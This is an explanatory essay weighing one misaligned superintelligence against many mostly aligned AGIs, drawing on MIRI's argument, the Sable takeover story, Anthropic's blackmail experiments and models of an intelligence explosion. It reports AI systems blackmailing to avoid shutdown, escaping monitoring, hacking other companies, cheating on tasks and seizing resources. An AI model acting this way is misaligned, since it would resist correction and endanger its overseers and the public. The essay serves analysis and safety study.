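# One misaligned superintelligence or many mostly aligned AGIs: what each would lead to, and which is more likely

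## The two futures and the four ways they differ

Discussions of the future of artificial intelligence often compare two outcomes. In one, a single AI system far more capable than any person ends up with goals its makers did not intend and takes control of the world. In the other, a great many capable systems work for different companies, governments and households. Most of these systems do what the people they work for want, and society has laws, monitoring and defences in place before they arrive.

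Suppose an AI system begins copying itself onto computers its developer does not own. If it is the only superintelligence, it can outthink everyone who might notice, and nobody has a comparable system to use against it. In a world with many AGIs, banks, network operators and police forces have AI systems about as capable as the escaped one, and somebody has rehearsed a response. Most people would rather live through the escape in the second world. The reason could be that there are many systems, that most of them are aligned, that the escaped system has no great lead, or that people had prepared. It is hard to tell which of these matter, because the usual comparison changes all four at once.

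### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but definitions differ on how capable it must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires it to perform most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for this with the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. The models of October 2025 fell short of that standard because they had a narrower range of abilities than educated adults, though they were far better at some tasks. Those models are now more than a year old, and Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think AGI is already here.

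Superintelligence is a much higher level of ability than AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", and Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. So one superintelligence and many AGIs differ in ability as well as in number.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Those people need not mean well, so a dictator's perfectly obedient system counts as aligned. "Mostly aligned" can mean that most systems in a population are aligned and some are not, which is how people usually picture it, or that each system's aims differ a little from the intended ones.

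The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading group on the book, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, prefers a stricter test, in which the holder must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.

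Readers of Grace's summary argued over whether history offers an example. One proposed the Spanish in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men twice brought down a large empire. Others objected that imported disease accounted for much of the Spanish success and that many local rebels joined them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too. He said its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy, and that it would become clear who was in charge only after the war ended.

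### One power at the top, or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, as would a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

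*Superintelligence* applied the idea to AI projects. In Grace's account, the book discusses whether some project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it will then use that advantage to form a singleton. The first could happen without the second, since a group of people might have the advantage but hold back from using it. Bostrom gave reasons to expect that a superintelligence would be less restrained than a human group.

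The usual explanation of how anyone could get so far ahead is older still. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and already made a good outcome conditional on what is now called alignment. In a passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, Good adds that this machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

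The literature calls a world with one such power "unipolar" and a world with several "multipolar". Raemon and Dakara define the multipolar case in *Multipolar Scenarios* as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. Plainer names are "single-system outcome" and "many-system outcome", as long as "single-system" also covers one group of people ruling through its AI. Whether such a group or the AI itself rules may matter a good deal to everyone else. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the present anarchy among states into a hierarchy that it leads, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control might take the top position itself.

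Outcomes with many systems also differ from one another. In Takahashi's multipolar scenario, the technology would allow one system to dominate, but treaties or rivalry prevent it. Because a treaty can fail, this scenario may still end with one system in control. In the "ecosystem" scenario, machine ability levels off before anyone can dominate, and the systems become so interdependent that society can't switch them off, just as it can't switch off the power grid.

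### What the popular contrast bundles together

A future with one misaligned superintelligence differs from a future with many mostly aligned AGIs in four ways: how many powerful systems there are, how well aligned they are, how much more capable they are than people and one another, and how well society has prepared.

AI systems can copy themselves, so the count should be of centres of control rather than individual copies. A million copies working to one plan count as one system. Conversely, Grace argues that all the copies of one AI might together far exceed the rest of humanity in ability and still hold no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control different copies.

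The alignment of AI systems varies independently of their number. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, two of which agree almost entirely about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. The "dominance" camp expects the first actor to build superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The "extinction" camp expects humanity to lose control of the superintelligence and to die out or be permanently disempowered. These two camps disagree about whether the operators can keep the system under their control, which is purely a question of alignment and control.

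The third camp, which Amadori and colleagues call "replacement", disputes the capability gap. Its members think AI will take over some or most human work without giving anyone the means to overpower everyone else. A system can be far ahead of people but barely ahead of rival AI systems, so these are two separate gaps. Takahashi argues that a slight edge over rivals in foresight and reaction time would not be enough to dominate them, because many prediction problems become so much harder as they grow that extra computing power adds little foresight. A system would therefore need orders of magnitude more computing power than any rival to be sure of its position.

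Preparation is easy to leave out because it concerns people and institutions. In a 2014 comment under Grace's summary, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world at the time, "due to the world being completely unprepared". But he would be surprised if that were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. It looks plausible now, so we can check his expectation.

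Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) shows how preparation can make up for imperfect alignment. Someone who hires a contractor, Bob, does not need him to share their goals. They pay him for the work and don't give him access to the company bank account, and the law deters theft. Society relies on arrangements like this. But the same precautions could fail without anyone noticing if Bob were much better at hacking or escaping detection. Security, monitoring and enforcement therefore have to improve as AI systems become more capable, although Carlsmith adds that other AI systems could help with that.

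Crossing just the number of systems with their alignment gives four futures, and the popular contrast uses two of them.

| | Aligned, or mostly so | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| One system in control | A friendly superintelligence that guarantees security and otherwise stays out of sight | A superintelligence that cooperates with its makers at first, then takes over |
| Many systems of comparable power | Systems that serve different owners and negotiate with one another on their behalf | Systems whose goals clash with one another's, and which ally against people anyway |

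The idea of a friendly superintelligence comes from Bostrom, who lists what a good singleton could do that many independent powers might never manage, such as ending arms races or stopping a scramble to colonise space that burns up the resources everyone is racing for. Bostrom also describes the danger of a singleton going bad. If one state among many adopts a ruinous system, rivals overtake it, people leave, and better-run neighbours serve as a model for reform, but a singleton has no rivals or neighbours to correct it in these ways.

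Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice between one superintelligent system and many "a real dilemma". A single system would have absolute power over humanity, which would constantly tempt anyone who could influence it. Systems that serve competing interests could greatly harm at least some people by competing, though Hibbard thinks they might foresee this and negotiate shared goals, much as people do in politics and trade.

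Many misaligned AI systems could ally against humans, as Thane Ruthenis argues in "A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans", one of the posts that Raemon and Dakara list. Having many systems is not reassuring in itself, since they will restrain one another on people's behalf only if they have some reason to.

### How a future would go, and how likely it is

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the name "polarity problem" for the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In their draft paper on the problem, they ask which outcome would be better for people before asking which is more likely. They suppose that each new AGI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned. If one system ends up in control, there is a ten per cent chance that it is aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them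 will be aligned. With fifty systems, that means five aligned ones on average, and the chance of having none is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half of one per cent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many systems would be safer. Their argument is bolder than the popular picture because it assumes that nine-tenths of the systems are misaligned, but it is also more fragile. The five aligned systems among the fifty could help people only if they had influence, and a long war among the AI systems could kill people as bystanders, a danger the two raise themselves. The arithmetic also assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If all fifty came from the same training process, they might in effect count as one system.

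None of this is evidence about whether many systems will survive. In his 2005 note, Bostrom also separated the question of whether a singleton would be good from the question of whether one will form. He wrote that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", and he thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one.

A forum post, *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, puts numbers on both questions. Its poles are nations. It gives a chance of 2/3 that the leading AI project will try for dominance by one nation, and 1/3 that it will try for a balance among several. An attempt at dominance has a 1/4 chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, by which the post means the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and an attempt at balance has a 3/4 chance. The overall risk is then

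P(catastrophe) = P(one) × P(catastrophe | one) + P(many) × P(catastrophe | many)

which comes to 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4, or about 58 per cent.

The inputs are one person's guesses, but they are useful for seeing how the two questions interact. If we swap the likelihoods, so that an attempt at balance becomes the more likely one, the total falls to about 42 per cent. Swapping the safety figures instead, so that dominance becomes the safer course, gives the same total. But in the first case people should work for a balance of power, while in the second they should hope that somebody wins. Neither a single figure for the risk from AI nor an answer to just one of the two questions can distinguish these cases.

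The post also shows that the label "multipolar" is ambiguous, because it can refer to the number of powerful nations or the number of AI systems. In one of its "multipolar" stories, the nuclear powers together build a single superintelligence aligned to all their governments.

The attention a future gets is poor evidence of how likely people think it is. According to Grace, Bostrom suggested that activists who want the most impact might plan for the scenarios where they have the most leverage, which may not be the most probable. Someone who thought a lone misaligned superintelligence would end humanity could spend a career on that risk even if they gave it a 5% chance.

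Neither answer settles the other, but what people do about one question can change the answer to the other. Hibbard expects corporations or nations close to building superintelligence to cut corners on the ethics of their designs to have a system at all, and *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* makes the same assumption about a state that rushes for dominance. In both cases, haste makes it more likely both that somebody will get there first and that what they build will be misaligned.

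## One superintelligence with the wrong goals

The best-known argument that a misaligned superintelligence would end humanity comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) makes this argument, as does the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The argument is that AI abilities will not stop at the human level, that systems that capable will pursue goals, that training will not give them the goals their makers intended, and that a superintelligence with other goals would kill everyone.

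All of this applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Steven Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know when that will happen, which methods will get there or exactly how the AI would win. They call those "hard calls" and the final outcome an "easy call". In the same way, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of water without being able to follow its molecules. They do not think alignment is impossible, and they would like people to build superintelligence one day, after learning how to direct its goals.

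### Abilities do not stop at the human level

MIRI's researchers expect AI to pass through the range of human ability quickly, as it did in the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and played better than any human after three days.

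They also see no physical reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, but a company can often get ten times as much computing power for its AI by connecting ten times as many chips.

AI can already do some mathematics that people could not. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with the company's AI model, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Alpöge released the proof in November 2026. It runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs.

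Other tasks may leave less room above the human level. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), notes that no machine can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and that AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people do, because weather is chaotic. But a struggle for control would be a contest, and Grace expects plenty of room above the human level in contests, where a player only has to be better than the opponent.

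The weak point in this argument is the claim in MIRI's essay *The Problem* that once AI can do something at all, it almost immediately far surpasses every human at it. In the comments on the forum version, a critic objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and true of Go only if "playing Go" means beating top professionals. A defender of the essay conceded that the passage was hyperbole.

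The essay's argument relies on AI jumping suddenly past human level. If AI stays near human level for a few years first, people can use it for safety research, and everyone can see what is coming. The critic thought such a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely. The defender doubted that it would change the practical conclusion that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

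### Capable systems will pursue goals

MIRI says a system has a goal if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in this sense. It never goes easy on an opponent, and if the opponent blocks one way of winning, it finds another.

MIRI argues that no system could be good at long tasks without behaving like this. Plans keep going wrong, so finishing a large project takes skill at getting around obstacles and a disposition to keep trying. Companies train for both because customers want them. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the book's short version of the argument, that a mind being trained to succeed "is being trained to want".

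Grace replies that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thermostat has a little, and one that could also open the windows would have more. A far more goal-directed system might keep a room at 68 degrees by rebuilding the house, paying for research and founding a mining empire. Only something near that extreme, which economists would call a utility maximiser, has a reason to control everything. Many useful systems could be less goal-directed than that. Grace imagines a household robot that runs only on reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and reliably tidies the house without ever looking for a new way to do it.

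Buyers may even prefer systems in the lower part of the scale, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Some people expect AI systems to move up the scale anyway by fixing their own inconsistencies, but Grace doubts that this always works. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular.

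Part of Grace's picture is out of date. In 2022 it was reasonable to imagine that most demand would be for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output and stop. Since then companies have built agents that carry out long software projects. But an agent that spends a day on an assigned task is still far from the mining empire, so the question of degree remains open.

### Why almost any goal gives reasons to seek power

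Suppose an AI's only goal is to get a ball to the top of a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. If someone switches the AI off, the ball will probably stay at the bottom, so the AI has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no fear of death. For almost any goal G,

P(G achieved | AI running) > P(G achieved | AI switched off)

The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. If the makers decide that the ball should go into the sea instead, the AI will judge their plan by its current goal, which the plan would fail to achieve. Money, computing power and influence are also useful to the AI because they help it deal with whatever might go wrong. Very different final goals lead to these same intermediate ones, a pattern researchers call "instrumental convergence".

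Two goals can lead to conflict even if they are compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two would still compete for energy if either project might fail without enough of it.

How much follows from this depends on the goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, call the argument the "Problem of Power-Seeking" and stress that it holds only under certain assumptions. It requires a long time horizon, for example. As Grace says, someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Some power-seeking also would not come close to causing extinction. Even *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which argues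 for the pessimistic conclusion, accepts that the case needs the stronger premise that a wide variety of goals favour strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity.

There is now some evidence of the milder tendency. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in their anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Some took what the post calls self-sacrificial action. This also fits the theory, because if several agents share a goal, each one's survival is only a means to it. The agents were a long way from taking over the world, but they sought resources while working on ordinary tasks.

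### Training will not give them the intended goals

The book focuses mostly on this step, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025). Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can tell from the numbers afterwards what those goals are. An AI would score well if it wanted what its makers want, but also if it wanted something else and had learned what they reward.

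Specialists divide the problem into "outer alignment", which means choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue, and "inner alignment", which means getting the system to adopt the chosen goal. MIRI considers the inner problem more basic because it thinks developers can't yet give a system any goal they choose, whether wise or unwise.

The main support is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, and it produced appetites that used to do this. People then invented junk food and contraception, which let them satisfy those appetites without spreading their genes. Adler likes the book's example of ice cream. Evolution explains why we enjoy fat and sugar, but hardly anyone could have predicted that we would want them frozen.

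Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the same thing happening to Mink, a chatbot that its makers train to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and cages people to keep them chatting with it forever. With one small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the human ones. With a larger complication, it prefers strings of nonsense to any conversation. In the last version, it prefers angry partners, for no reason anyone could have foreseen. In all four versions, Mink would have told its makers during training that it wanted good conversations with people.

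Engineers can safely test an AI for such things only while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. One of the essay's defenders compared this to raising a dragon in a city. However well the hatchling behaves, its owners have to guess correctly, the first time, how the adult will behave. If two dozen things change as it grows, the owners might notice early signs of twelve and anticipate six more, but the other six would still surprise them.

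Kraus finds the analogies shaky because no engineer watched over evolution, pausing it to run tests and make changes. The critic in the forum comments added that a difference between the test and the real thing matters only if it is relevant. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This critic would find a superintelligence frightening if it might already be working against its owners, because it would then behave well until it could win.

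Grace objects that alignment may not need to be perfect. People's own values differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse for you, on average, than having other people decide the future. Grace also argues that machine learning can get very close to what it learns from. Yudkowsky once argued that human value is so fragile that leaving out a single component, such as boredom, would ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks very wrong, yet programs that generate faces almost never leave out the nose.

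But Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its makers' values, since its real values could be anything. MIRI is worried about this kind of system. So the two sides disagree less about how accurately AI can learn human values than about whether it will adopt the values it learns or only pretend to.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Experiments can test part of this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, uses fictional scenarios that give a model the chance to do something unethical in pursuit of its goal. In one, the model reads a company's emails, learns that an executive is about to wipe it, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Across three such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

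Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resisted temptation, but the rate only fell to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the sample answers also explained why the good behaviour was right, and to about 1% with a larger set of such answers. They then trained the model on situations unlike those in the tests: conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This worked just as well with a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best in a broader audit of misbehaviour.

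Another experiment used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about admirable AIs. This training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a further test, training on such documents still helped after the model had gone through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers.

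These results count against the idea that training always changes only surface behaviour, but they also support part of MIRI's worry. Training on cases like the test improved the test score without improving behaviour in separate audits, so a company that looked only at the score would have thought it had solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good conduct may have been partly tied to the Claude character.

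Kutasov and colleagues write that their auditing cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own, and they call aligning superintelligent models an unsolved problem. None of their experiments put a model in a position where it could actually take over, which is the case MIRI cares about.

How much we can infer from today's good behaviour is therefore a matter of judgement, and well-informed people disagree. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that they agreed on more than he had expected. But they disagreed about how well AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat us, and about how relevant it is that current AIs "seem to be pretty nice".

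The MIRI argument is strongest against anyone who thinks present methods will keep working. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, does not think they will. According to Patel's (2026) summary of their conversation in *Paul Christiano*, he expects better training rewards to help for the next few generations of models but gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan because they think an AI able to solve alignment would already be too intelligent and dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone, and the Anthropic results make such an AI a little easier to imagine.

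### Why the institute expects death

MIRI gives three reasons to expect that a superintelligence that did not care about people would kill them rather than ignore them, trade with them or keep them around. First, people depend on sunlight, water, food and air, all of which an AI could put to other uses. Second, people are potential competitors, if only because they could build another superintelligence with different goals. Third, even an AI that had nothing to fear from people might kill them by accident. If it quickly built self-replicating factories, their waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

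Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence might trade with humans rather than destroy them. By the law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains from trading with someone worse, because each can concentrate on what they do relatively well. MIRI answers that the law fails when the stronger side would gain more by overpowering the weaker one. Once people had cars, for example, they did not keep trading with horses, and they turned many of the surplus horses into glue.

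The horse comparison shows that being useful won't protect us, but it leaves open whether an AI might care about people slightly, as many people care about horses. MIRI thinks this unlikely because most possible goals leave no room for human life, and compares the future to a lottery in which most tickets lose. That comparison only works if training draws goals more or less at random, whereas training is an attempt to choose them. The argument that a misaligned AI would kill us therefore depends almost entirely on the argument about training. Kokotajlo told Patel that unless AI companies slow down substantially, misaligned AIs will probably be running things in a couple of years, but he did not think that everyone would probably be dead by then.

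To judge whether the AI could win, MIRI asks us to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do almost two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would still take time. But people who build space probes manage with few tests because they plan so carefully, and fast thinkers could plan every project that carefully.

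Grace doubts that individual intelligence brings much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean because other people built up the necessary knowledge and institutions. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann on the staff. Grace argues that an AI somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann would not conquer the world either. This is a good objection to the idea that the first AI to pass the human level would be unstoppable. It has much less force against MIRI's nation of scientists, which is itself a society, so a lot again depends on how long it takes to get from that first AI to such a society.

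### The story of Sable

The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that a company named DeepAI has just finished training. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one illustration of how things might go. The summaries by Alexander and Kraus give these stages, each of which depends on certain assumptions.

| Stage | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| DeepAI runs Sable on all its chips at once to solve hard mathematical problems, and Sable becomes much more capable during the run | Extra chips can make a finished model far more intelligent all at once |
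| Sable begins to think in terms that its monitoring system can't follow, and decides to escape | The company overlooks a visible warning sign |
| It influences the training of the public version, whose copies later join forces and run the full model in secret | Aims can pass from one model to the next, and security is weak |
| It gathers money, computing power and human helpers, and sabotages rival companies | Investigators blame human hackers |
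| It starts a pandemic, and people give it more and more computing power to find cures | Nobody suspects an AI of causing the disease |
| It becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people, who die by its design or from the heat of its industry | Machines can do all the work that keeps the data centres running |

In the story, Sable does not kill everyone at the start, because it needs people to maintain the data centres. They survive for as long as it depends on them. Sable also puts off making itself more intelligent, because even a superhuman AI finds alignment hard, and it has not yet worked out how to give a successor the same goals.

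Kraus objects that the society in the story takes few precautions. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends, yet DeepAI does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt the model uncritically, and there is no meaningful regulation. People could also strengthen each obstacle that Sable gets past. For instance, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a stronger one writes.

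A real AI system has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so we can compare the Sable story with real events. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI's agents got loose in May 2026, the company gave only a partial explanation at the end of July, and the public learned in August that things had been much worse. This is closer to sleepwalking than Kraus expected. But people traced the attacks to AI within a few months, whereas nobody in the story suspects Sable during a years-long plague.

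A single comparison settles little, whether it holds or fails, because the book makes no claim about the route. This also frustrates some of its critics. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat the book as the nearest thing to a canonical case for doom and object, as their title *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* suggests, that its story can't be falsified.

Alexander objects to the sudden jump in ability during the run on DeepAI's chips. Most people who worry about AI expect many competing systems that improve gradually over years. The invented scaling technique instead makes the story about one AI that goes from safe to dangerous within hours. Alexander says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, it is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should defend it. If they don't, it is hard to see why they included it.

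The argument about training does not depend on the number of systems, so its conclusion could stand without the assumption of a single superintelligence. The defender who compared AI to a dragon also considered a hundred dragons, each with an owner who believes it is loyal, and thought the owners would face the same problem. Kraus suggests that billions of other capable AI agents might stop a superintelligence from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer those agents either, so the agents could make deals with each other that leave people out. Kraus thinks aligning the agents may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, and that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent collusion on that scale.

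## Whether one AI project can pull away from the rest

Sable wins in the book's story partly because no other company has an AI close to it. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one project could get that far ahead. They debated it again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records. "Foom" is a nickname for the sudden take-off that Yudkowsky expected.

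Hanson thought AI would change the world gradually, as farming and industry did. According to the summary in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected many people to improve many technologies over decades or centuries. Each invention would give others something to build on, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. In such a world even the leading project depends on other people's inventions, so it can't get far ahead.

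Yudkowsky thought an AI that could improve itself would need little from anyone else. In 2008, he expected such an AI to become superintelligent in "weeks or less" once its self-improvement passed a critical point (quoted in Luuk 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). A rival a few months behind would then be too late to matter.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's book of the debate (2013) ends with a later paper in which Yudkowsky put the question in economic terms. If a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, are the gains large enough for its progress to speed up, or do they dwindle? Researchers now have rough estimates of the answer.

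### How AI research could speed itself up

Self-improvement has turned out to mean AI systems doing the work of an AI company's researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* As AI systems get better and faster at research, a company in effect has more researchers. Those researchers build better AI systems, and the workforce grows again. If the loop ran fast enough, it would bring about Good's intelligence explosion and compress years of advances into months or less.

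They concentrate on software because a company can use a better program almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of design and factory building.

A leading AI company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks during runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power than today's systems.

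AI companies have already automated a good deal of their work. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI completed 1% of research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues describe four frictions that could slow progress. The best studied is diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and extra researchers often duplicate one another's work. The other three are limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time.

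Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones.

Data is a related worry, because after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. The same method may work for AI research, since a program can often measure whether a change helped.

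One critic, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work lies in turning vague aims into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He also describes a study he helped fund, which compared the training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data improved mainly through filtering and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other subject. If so, AI could automate much of that work too. Fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world comes slowly, may be harder to automate.

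There are models of tasks that resist automation, but hardly any measurements. In one model that Chan and colleagues cite, an explosion is still possible in principle if people automate both software and hardware research fast enough.

The last friction is training time. A large training run can take three months or more, and the next generation of AI researchers can't start work until it finishes. Companies can shorten the wait by improving a finished model repeatedly or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows by how much.

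### The returns to research effort

Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software quality eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose *r* is 1.4 and AI does all the research. Doubling the workforce then leads to 1.4 doublings of software quality. Better software enlarges the workforce in proportion, so the workforce grows by more than the original doubling, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if *r* is below 1, it slows.

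Chan and colleagues start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of software quality is

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

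where c is a constant. The growth rate rises along with A if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI research and got central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace, then nine doublings take

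4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that *r* stays the same and that none of the other frictions slows progress.

The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, and for one it runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, which would make them too low.

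Even an exact value of *r* would not be enough to confirm the seventeen-month figure, which depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although economists usually expect researchers to get in one another's way. Halving both λ and β leaves *r* unchanged, but the same calculation then gives about 32 months.

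### Why the length of each cycle matters

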